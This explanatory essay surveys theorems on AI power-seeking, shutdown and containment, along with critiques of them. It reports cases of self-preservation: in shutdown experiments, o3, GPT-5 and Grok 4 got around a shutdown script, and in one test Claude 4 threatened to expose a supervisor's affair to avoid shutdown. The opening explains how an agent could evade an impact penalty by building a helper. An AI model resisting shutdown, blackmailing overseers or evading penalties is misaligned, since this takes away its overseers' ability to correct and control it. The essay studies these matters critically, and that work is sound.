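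A capable agent could also get around the penalty by building a helper. The formula covers only the first agent's actions and abilities. If that agent builds a helper to pursue the main goal and then does nothing ($\varnothing$) forever, its penalty is exactly zero from then on, whatever the helper does. Building the helper might incur a penalty, but the agent could design the helper to keep the measured abilities steady, for instance by holding the first agent back. One partial fix is to use the main goal as the auxiliary goal, which penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. Even then, a helper that restrains its builder at the right moments can keep the measured change small.

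In the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner still thought the method could help keep robots from breaking things, but was less hopeful about using it to control very powerful AI. Even with a perfect measure, Turner expected competing companies to keep raising the amount of impact they allowed. Turner said the method might help an agent accept shutdown in some settings, but "I don't think you should call an AUP agent corrigible", at least if it is capable enough.

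Turner also said that in 2019 there was no formal explanation of why protecting random goals should protect anything people care about. The search for one led to the theorems about power-seeking.

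## Theorems that optimal agents seek power or resist shutdown

The power-seeking theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 after the results had become much broader. AI safety researchers had argued for years that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which they called instrumental convergence. The theorems prove a narrow version of this idea, for agents that behave optimally in finite, fully observable worlds. The abstract describes this version fairly accurately, but the title sounds like a proof of the general idea.

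### Three places to end up

Suppose a robot has to settle permanently in a loading dock, a storeroom or a state called Off. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so how it gets there doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three places.

| Off | Dock | Storeroom | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Dock |
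| 1 | 3 | 2 | Dock |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Storeroom |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Storeroom |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orderings. It can't be best in more than half, because exchanging the rewards of Off and the dock turns any ordering in which Off is best into one in which the dock is best. Different orderings stay different after the exchange, so shutdown isn't best in at least as many orderings as it is.

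Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, listing every way of reassigning its rewards to the states (its *orbit*), and counting how many of these favour each option. A tie is enough, so if the dock were the only alternative to Off, one ordering would favour each and the formal statement would hold in both directions. But the condition must hold for every reward function, whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 0, 0 and 1,000.

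In the warehouse robot example at the start, the claim about "most rewards" assumed independent draws from a single distribution. Counting orderings doesn't require that assumption, but it also doesn't show how likely a particular ordering is. According to a footnote in the paper, designers may be more likely to choose some orderings than others.

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

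$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and $E$ averages over many reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction turns the total into a reward per step. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, Off scores 1/2, the average of one draw. A state with a choice between two permanent places scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and a state with three such places to choose from scores 3/4.

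An action counts as power-seeking in this sense if it leads to states with higher scores. The definition matches one that philosophers use, but it doesn't involve people, money or weapons. A robot that can still reach the dock and the storeroom has more power than one that has switched itself off, even though no one else has lost power.

### Theorem and conjecture

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has two main results about behaviour. Proposition 6.9, which covers every discount rate, shows that if one action leaves open every option that another does, once the states have been relabelled, then at least as many orderings favour the first action as the second. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries this requires "hard-to-satisfy". Theorem 6.13 and its corollary apply more widely but assume the agent maximises its average reward. They show that an optimal agent tends not to end up in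 any given state.

The corollary applies to shutdown because models usually represent it as a state with no way out. It equally implies that optimal robots tend not to stay forever in the middle of an empty room. But a robot can pass through the middle of the room on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

The table sorts the main claims in the abstract that Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS and in the paper's discussion.

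| Claim | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certain symmetries are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power | Abstract | Theorem |
| In such environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open or, for average reward, heading for larger sets of end states | Abstract | Theorem, with "most" as a count of orderings |
| Many environments with a shutdown have these symmetries | Abstract | Observation, with examples |
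| Agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them | Discussion | Extrapolation, not labelled as one |
| Far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others | Discussion | Conjecture, labelled |
| The key conclusions will generalise beyond optimal policies in finite worlds | Discussion | Expectation, labelled |

Of these claims, the one about deactivation has the weakest wording. The theorem covers a case with a human operator only if somebody has first included the operator and the switch in the model and checked the symmetries. According to the discussion, nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies disempower anyone else, and the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Readers who reach the discussion can therefore tell nearly all of the conjectures from the theorems.

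### A vase and a one-way street

Earlier versions were worded less carefully. One presented the claim about resources as a theorem's result. The abstract of another, from 2021, said that one should expect optimal policies to seek power for "most prior beliefs one might ..." about the reward function. A belief here is a probability distribution over reward functions, and "most" again means most of its permutations. An engineer who is certain that Off has the highest reward holds one of the minority beliefs, and the theorem is no reason for her to change her mind. The wording in the NeurIPS abstract, "most reward functions", is easier to read correctly.

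A reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper objected to that abstract online. Their main complaint was that the paper gave no simple description of the environments its central claim applied to. Turner disagreed with most of the criticism but conceded that the paper lacked this description.

They also disagreed about the paper's suggestion that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in the agent's way, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The reader pointed out that many reward functions ignore the vase, and that each one favouring an intact vase can be turned into one favouring a broken vase by exchanging "intact" and "broken". Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking the vase *immediately*, since an agent with an intact vase can still break it later. The word "immediately" is in the published paper. The reader was right about whether the vase survives.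 In the simplest version, where the only outcomes are an intact vase and a broken one, the orderings split evenly between them.

Another of the reader's examples was a car on a one-way street with five stops, the last of them equivalent to shutdown. At each stop the car can stay or drive on, but it can't go back. Staying at the first stop keeps all five options open, so it is the power-seeking action. Yet the first stop ranks highest in only one out of five orderings of the stops, so driving on is optimal for most reward functions. Turner answered that the car still ends up before the last stop in four out of five orderings, as the theorem predicts. Both were right, because avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are different things, and the theorems link them only where two actions lead to separate futures, as at a fork in the road. The paper's appendix has a similar example, in which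 the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

The paper uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate its corollary: most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, because death is one end state and survival leads to thousands. The reader noted that if a ghost moves at random, a living player can't be certain of reaching any particular end state, so the exact match that the corollary requires no longer holds. The corollary therefore doesn't prove that surviving is best for most reward functions in that case, though it may be. Turner and colleagues mention this difficulty under future work.

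The reader advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, because the title could give that impression and a well-known critic had already read an early version that way. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the paper now had enough caveats.

### Dropping optimality

Because real agents are rarely optimal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is *retargetable* from outcome A to outcome B if, whenever a setting makes it choose A, some permutation of that setting makes it choose B. If each setting that leads to A has $n$ of these permutations, and the permuted settings are all different, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the robot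 example, Off's reward can be swapped with the dock's or the storeroom's, so $n = 2$, and the table has four orderings that lead the robot to avoid shutdown and two that lead it to shut down.

The condition is very general. Even a procedure that ignores its reward function and picks one of the three places at random satisfies it, because two of the three places aren't Off. The theorem only counts outcomes, so in the language of the title this procedure "tends to seek power", although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

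Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds the way out, so changing its rewards cannot make it leave. From this they argue that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that advanced agents may therefore tend to seek power in the real world. They introduce part of this argument with "Here is some speculation", and in the abstract they write only that the results "suggest a safety risk".

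The same abstract describes the earlier paper's result less precisely. It says that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive, but it doesn't mention the symmetries. The one-way street is fully observable, yet most reward functions there favour giving up options.

### Turner's second thoughts

Another researcher told Turner early on that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, so it is more like a complete cheat sheet than like skill. Turner argued back at the time but later called not listening "a serious error".

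Turner had also come to think that the theorems' defenders, Turner included, misunderstood reward. Reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network during training, and the trained network may end up pursuing something other than reward, or nothing in particular. The sequel's abstract reflects this change. The version in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says that agents will not be "perfectly optimal", while the later version says that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

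In May 2023 Turner added a note to a 2021 blog post that had presented the theorems as the beginning of an explanation of why alignment is so hard. Turner wrote that the post was beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that the post may harm readers' intuitions. Turner also added disclaimers about reward to the 2021 paper.

Turner had changed his view of the linking assumption, that a reward function in the model corresponds to a goal in a trained machine. He did not retract the first paper, and no one had found a mistake in the proofs. He has written of still being "proud of" that paper, and thinks the sequel has a chance of applying to realistic agents. Few authors have criticised the relevance of their own theorems so openly, but a reader who finds only the paper's abstract won't learn of his criticism.

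### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he counts the 2021 paper among the works that defend concerns about existential risk, and argues that the case for that risk needs a much stronger claim than the theorems supply, namely that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people would find money useful for their goals, but very few rob banks, because they have other goals as well.

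Thorstad calls the first problem *premise shifting*. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which matters once a machine is already doing something catastrophic, but they don't show that a machine would do anything catastrophic. An agent with more power in the paper's sense could use it to save whales. This is a fair objection to some uses of the paper, but less fair to the paper itself, which labels the step from shutdown to resources a conjecture. Resistance to shutdown would still matter if machines became dangerous for some other reason.

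The second objection uses an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single Off state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave Dreamland and can do nothing there except, for instance, count sheep. If Dreamland has four states and the robot's only alternatives are still the dock and the storeroom, Dreamland contains the best of the six states in two thirds of the orderings. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

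Defenders of the theorems can accept this conclusion, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents retire. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are alike and value them equally. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument, because we can then no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

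The reader in 2021 had raised a related problem. Suppose every state includes a log of all the agent's actions, and the log keeps growing after shutdown. Then every state leads to equally many futures and, with independent random rewards, has equal power. Turner agreed that the tendency disappears in such a model, but answered that real goals have structure and don't assign unrelated rewards to every entry in a log. That is probably also the best answer to Dreamland. But then the conclusion depends on which features of the world an agent's goals refer to, and the theorems can't establish which features those are.

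### Goals that an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad gives the value 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favor wicked acts without making such acts more likely. We can't conclude anything about a particular agent without knowing how it acquired its goals.

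Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner also tried to show that the permutations aren't far-fetched. Adding a few lines that swap some states turns a short program for a harmless reward function into a program for a power-seeking one. Under a prior that favours short programs, power-seeking functions therefore can't be vanishingly rare. But the guarantee is weak. If the swap takes 15 extra bits to describe, the argument shows only that power-seeking functions are at least about 1/33,000 as probable as the harmless ones. Turner thinks the true figure is much higher, but hasn't proved it.

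Krakovna and Kramar (2023) made the most direct attempt to connect the theorems to training, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the reward functions that would have produced optimal behaviour in training, and assume the agent has learned one of them. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to states it has never seen. If the learned rewards make shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of another new state to which the agent can keep returning means shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Both reward functions fit the training equally well, because training gave no information about either state. If shutdown is one of ten states in the new situation to which the agent can keep returning, it is best in only one in ten orderings of their rewards.

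Krakovna and Kramar's abstract says that a trained agent is "likely" to avoid shutdown "under some simplifying assumptions". The result depends mainly on the assumption that all the reward functions that fit the training are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that trained models generalise to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. This seems right about current language models, although they don't generalise perfectly. Krakovna and Kramar included training in the argument, but they assumed that it gives no information about rewards in new situations, so the argument still relies on counting permutations.

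Thorstad's evidence that models have learned good values is also thin in places. In one example, GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sound moral reasons. That answer shows that the model understands the question, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do as an agent with the means to act.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, finding some truth in instrumental convergence but limits to its predictive value. It argues that the predictions are more reliable the more we expect agents to have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The theorems would then be more informative about the scenario that worries people than about a warehouse robot.

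### A theorem about pressing the button

Elliott Thornley's 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem* doesn't count goals at all. Its theorem, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates it, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- **Menu-independence.** Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
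- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Monotonicity.** It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.** Moving probability between prospects it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Backward induction.** It predicts its own later choices and decides now in light of them.
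- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation.** It cares about what follows from its actions towards the button, not about those actions themselves.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 0, and that the chance of someone pressing the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it encourages pressing. Interfering then has an expected value of 9, leaving the button alone 5 and encouraging pressing 1. An agent will leave the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes or lacks a preference between them.

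Thorstad doesn't contest the theorem, but argues that it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found in the street than not eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes when it is given an order.

A request can change an agent's preference in two ways. First, the agent may take it as a warning. If the agent now thinks there is a 20% chance that continuing will lead to a disaster worth −100, continuing is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$. By Thornley's theorem, the agent will then try to get the button pressed. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which fails in the same way if the agent is too confident. Second, the agent may care about complying with requests as such. It then violates the last assumption, because it is no longer indifferent between interfering with the button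 and leaving it alone.

Neither reply covers agents that are indifferent to human wishes, which are the ones people most want to be able to switch off. Thorstad answers that someone has to argue that such agents are likely, and the theorem doesn't show that they are. The second reply has a further difficulty, because an agent that dislikes disobeying orders but would rather keep running has a reason to prevent people from giving the order to shut down. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that agents not do this.

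The theorem may be more useful to designers than to forecasters, since it lists what designers would have to change. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, train agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. These agents choose at random between a short game and a long one, then collect close to the maximum number of coins in the game they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent would still choose the short game half the time even if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins.

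### What trained models can add

Experiments can test whether trained models resemble the agents in these theorems, but they can't confirm or refute the theorems. The most detailed study in Thorstad's review is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and went on to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

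An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% only when Grok 4 was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once they were told that the way to shut down was to keep requesting the next problem. Explaining the reason for the shutdown had the same effect, even when the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

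A simpler explanation than the power-seeking theorems for the high rates in the original experiment is that the models had a task to finish and no clear instruction to stop. The drop after one added sentence is more informative, because shutdown closed off exactly as many options as before, yet two of the models now complied almost every time. A new instruction changes what a model is trying to do, and the theorems allow for a minority of goals that favour shutdown. If people can reliably give a model one of those goals by asking, the proportion of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is a poor guide to its behaviour.

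Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is too generous, because the three models that resisted most were the most capable, and worries about shutdown are mainly about systems more capable still. All of these models date from 2025 and have successors. In a separate test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, which is hard to explain as confusion about instructions.

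One contrived scenario doesn't show how often a model would behave this way, and the maths task involved no serious harm. A closer test of the theorems would train many agents on different goals and count how many resist shutdown in new situations. That would replace the assumption that all orderings are equally likely with a measurement, at least for the kind of agent trained.

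## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be contained or verified

Another group of theorems is about what anyone can find out about a program before running it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the program being intelligent, and it does not establish whether people could contain a superintelligence in the ordinary sense of "contain".

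### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Reading the code often shows which, but not always. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a few lines of code that search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If the program stops when it finds one, it runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

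Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose somebody had a detector that takes any program, always answers, and is always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. If the detector's answer is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops at once. The detector is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

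### From a harm detector to a halting detector

Alfonseca and colleagues get from halting to harm as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always answers, correctly, whether running a program $R$ on an input $D$ will harm people.
2. Pick any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world so that this part can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an operation that harms people.
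3. If $T$ never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful operation. So HaltHarm harms people exactly if $T$ stops.
4. Without running HaltHarm, give its code to Harm. The answer reveals whether $T$ stops.
5. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, which would make Harm a halting detector. No halting detector exists, so Harm can't exist either.

For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and releases a toxin if it finds one is dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A perfect harm detector would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question of that form. Nayebi's undecidability result for hacked agents uses the same construction.

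The step from harm to containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks everything, such as locking the machine in a bunker with no way out, doesn't qualify because it also blocks harmless actions. They do discuss complete isolation, using the example of a Faraday cage, and object that people would lose the benefits of the machine. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't bear on whether containment is possible.

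The proof assumes only that a superintelligence can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that its language includes a harmful operation. An ordinary laptop meets the first condition, apart from its limited memory. So does a patient person with paper, pencil and rubber, according to a remark by Turing that the paper quotes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their result also applies to ordinary computers. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but concede that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

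In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected to the assumption itself. They pointed out that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. This seems right, since an AI that can run any program need not run every program it encounters.

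### What a cautious checker can do

The theorem excludes a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction. It allows checkers whose only mistakes are on the safe side.

| Checker | Approves a harmful program | Fails to approve a harmless one | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | Never | Never | No |
| Rejects everything | Never | Always | Yes |
| Approves only code without the harmful operation | Never | Sometimes | Yes, if programs can't write and run new code |
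| Approves a program once it finds a proof of safety | Never | Sometimes, because it searches forever | Yes |

Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They don't mention that all the errors can be false alarms. They also conclude that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to "guarantee a null catastrophic risk" from another. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, since a checker that rejects everything provides this guarantee.

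A cautious checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it would reject. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under those restrictions. They may be right, but they support this claim with a paragraph of argument, and their proof does not cover it.

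The proof also makes harm too easy to recognise, because all harm comes from a single, clearly labelled operation. A guard could let HaltHarm run and block that operation whenever the program reaches it, which would prevent the harm whether or not $T$ halts. Real harm isn't labelled, and the same message or purchase may be harmless one day and disastrous the next, depending on what other people do with it. Recognising harm is probably the larger problem for anyone who wants to contain a real system, and the theorem assumes this problem is already solved.

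Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard such questions are in practice. A busy beaver is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record for five states, set in 1989, was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 nobody knew whether it was the best possible, because about 40 other machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, but no such result can settle the general problem, which is undecidable.

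### From "total containment" to "uncontrollable"

The abstract of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* claims that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". It also states the main assumption, that a superintelligence contains all the programs a universal machine can run, but doesn't explain that "total" means never blocking a harmless action. Its last sentence is wrong as worded, because it calls simulating such a program "theoretically (and practically) impossible", and a universal machine can by definition simulate any program. But the machine can't always find out in finite time that the program will never do harm.

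The title omits the abstract's qualifiers "total" and "in principle". The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further by replacing containment with control, and states that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". It also leaves out the abstract's assumption. The press release makes this stronger claim three times before a sentence near the end comes close to the theorem, explaining that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

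The release also quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that a containment algorithm might "inadvertently halt its own operations", so that nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already contained it. The claim about the algorithm halting itself is not in the proof. The uncertainty about whether it has finished is a real difficulty, because a checker that never errs must sometimes fail to answer. But if the operators keep the AI switched off until they have an answer, a checker that never finishes is useless but not dangerous.

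According to the release, the researchers also "demonstrate" that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. People can still recognise a chess program, even though the same theorem means that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it plays legal chess.

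News sites mostly kept to the release:

- TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) was the most careful and quoted the assumption from the abstract in full.
- Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) answered its own question in the rest of the headline with "Scientists think not".
- Process Online's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) turned a result about algorithms into a prediction.

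IMDEA Networks, the institute of another of the researchers, published nearly the same text under a much better title, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. ScienceAlert wrote that once a system works at a level above its programmers, "we can no longer set limits". The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also has an AI-generated entry on the story, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), which attributes it to "multiple studies" and calls it a credible future hazard.

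Journalists did most of the exaggerating about the "kill switch" in 2016. In this case, the headlines closely paraphrase a title and a press release that the researchers' own institutions supplied.

The claim has also grown stronger over time. An opinion piece in Scientific American said that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, citing work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's survey with Mario Brcic is more guarded. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit their use. They also conclude that halting-type impossibility results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is true of a method that has to handle every program, but not of every individual system.

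### Safe, or merely accurate

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California have described essentially the same theorem in two ways. In September 2025, they proved that no system can be a "Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence". In May 2026, they retitled the paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*.

The later version uses these definitions:

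- **Accurate.** The system never makes a false claim, but may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted.** Some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level.** Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

One of their proofs uses a puzzle program much like Turing's. The program runs the system on the program's own code to find out whether the program will ever stop. It stops if the answer is "never stops" and otherwise runs forever.

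| The system's answer | What the program does | Was the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Stops" | Runs forever | No |
| "Never stops" | Stops | No |
| "Don't know" | Runs forever | No claim made |

When asked whether the program stops, an accurate system has to answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out and conclude that the program never stops. That person has solved a problem that the system can't, so the system isn't human-level.

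The human has an advantage only because they are allowed to assume that the system is accurate, and the proof that the program never stops depends on that assumption. The system could safely state that if it is accurate, the program never stops, and a second AI that trusted the first could solve the puzzle as easily as a person. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and outsiders who trust it, not between machines and people. Panigrahy and Sharan partly acknowledge this, writing that they don't argue for the "strict superiority of human reasoning".

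"Human-level" is also a very high standard here, because an AI that outperformed every mathematician alive would still miss it if it couldn't answer one puzzle about itself. But the result doesn't depend on demanding perfect accuracy. In another theorem, the system only has to give probabilities correct to within 0.25, yet it always abstains on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time. A version for finite problems shows that the system needs almost $T$ steps to settle some questions of size $T$ that a person who trusts it can answer with a short proof.

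The theorems and proofs changed little between the versions, but the new wording would give readers a very different impression. In the theorem about planning, for example, "safe and trusted" became "accurate and trusted", and "AGI" became "human-level reasoning". Under the first version's definition, a system that gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent would have counted as safe, and one that got a train time wrong would not. Both versions define their terms, so neither states anything false, but "safe" suggested more than its definition covered, while "accurate" is used in close to its ordinary sense. The new abstract also limits its core finding to "our formal definitions of these notions".

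Panigrahy and Sharan give no reason for the change in the published paper. They now thank anonymous reviewers for "helpful feedback", so peer review may have prompted the change, but this is a guess. They kept "safety" as a keyword and added a theorem about checking whether programs enter harmful states. That theorem is still about judging other programs, and it assumes that the judging system never enters a harmful state itself, so it can hardly show that a harmless human-level system is impossible.

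### More impossibility papers

Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 draw broad conclusions from similar mathematics.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, state that their research proves perfect alignment to be "mathematically unattainable". The 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, already called full alignment a mathematical impossibility. As the article describes it, the proof uses the halting problem to show that controllability is undecidable, and infers from this that nobody can force alignment. That doesn't follow. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it plays legal chess moves, but this doesn't mean that every chess program makes illegal ones. The experiments don't support the inference either, because they measured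 how opinions shifted across 1,029 comments in ten debates between language models, not whether alignment can be forced.

*The Alignment Trap* claims five impossibilities. One is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all policies, meaning that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. This doesn't by itself mean that safe policies are hard to specify, since the number 7 also has measure zero among the real numbers and is easy to write down. Another claimed impossibility is that verifying safety is "coNP-complete". Such problems are decidable, and the label describes how hard the worst cases are believed to be. A system designed to be easy to check need not be one of those cases.

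*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also covers machines that rewrite themselves. Its abstract concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. Yet a machine could keep learning new functions while a fixed filter clips every output to an allowed range, and a proof about the filter would cover all future versions of the machine. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such filters but classes them among the "mandatory structural sacrifices", so the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as general intelligence. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

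### Two titles against their theorems

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan writes $P(x)$ for the claim that $x$, a record of an input, an output and a policy, complies with the policy. The theorem is that for large enough $n$, a sound verifier can never prove

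$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

The proof is a classical argument by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose a verifier could prove, for some string $x$, that every description of $x$ needs more than a million bits. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits could then search through possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the $x$ in it. That program would itself be a description of $x$ in about 10,000 bits, which contradicts what the verifier proved.

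This argument doesn't depend on what $P(x)$ means. The verifier fails because it can't prove that $x$ is complex, and it would also fail if $P(x)$ meant "$x$ is written in zeros and ones". The argument doesn't show that a verifier can't prove $P(x)$ alone, which is all that a safety certificate requires. For example, suppose a car's policy is never to exceed 50 km/h, and a record contains a camera image of a million random pixels as the input and 48 km/h as the output. The record is extremely complex, but a verifier can certify it by comparing two numbers. Hasan's corollary, that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity, is false for a policy like this.

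As a remedy, Hasan suggests attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But the paper defines verification as the existence of such a proof, so if the corollary were true, some of these proofs wouldn't exist. The theorem is correct but irrelevant to the title and abstract.

The title *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* matches its theorem much better. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. A rulebook is "checkable" if each of its verdicts comes with finite evidence that a machine can verify. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", running a program long enough will confirm any violation, but no sound rulebook can confirm every compliant program. For the rules "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no rulebook can confirm all the violations and nothing else either.

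For a given sound rulebook, the proof constructs a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound rulebook therefore can't certify it, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. If the rulebook's checker is $n$ bits long, the program is only about $n$ bits long.

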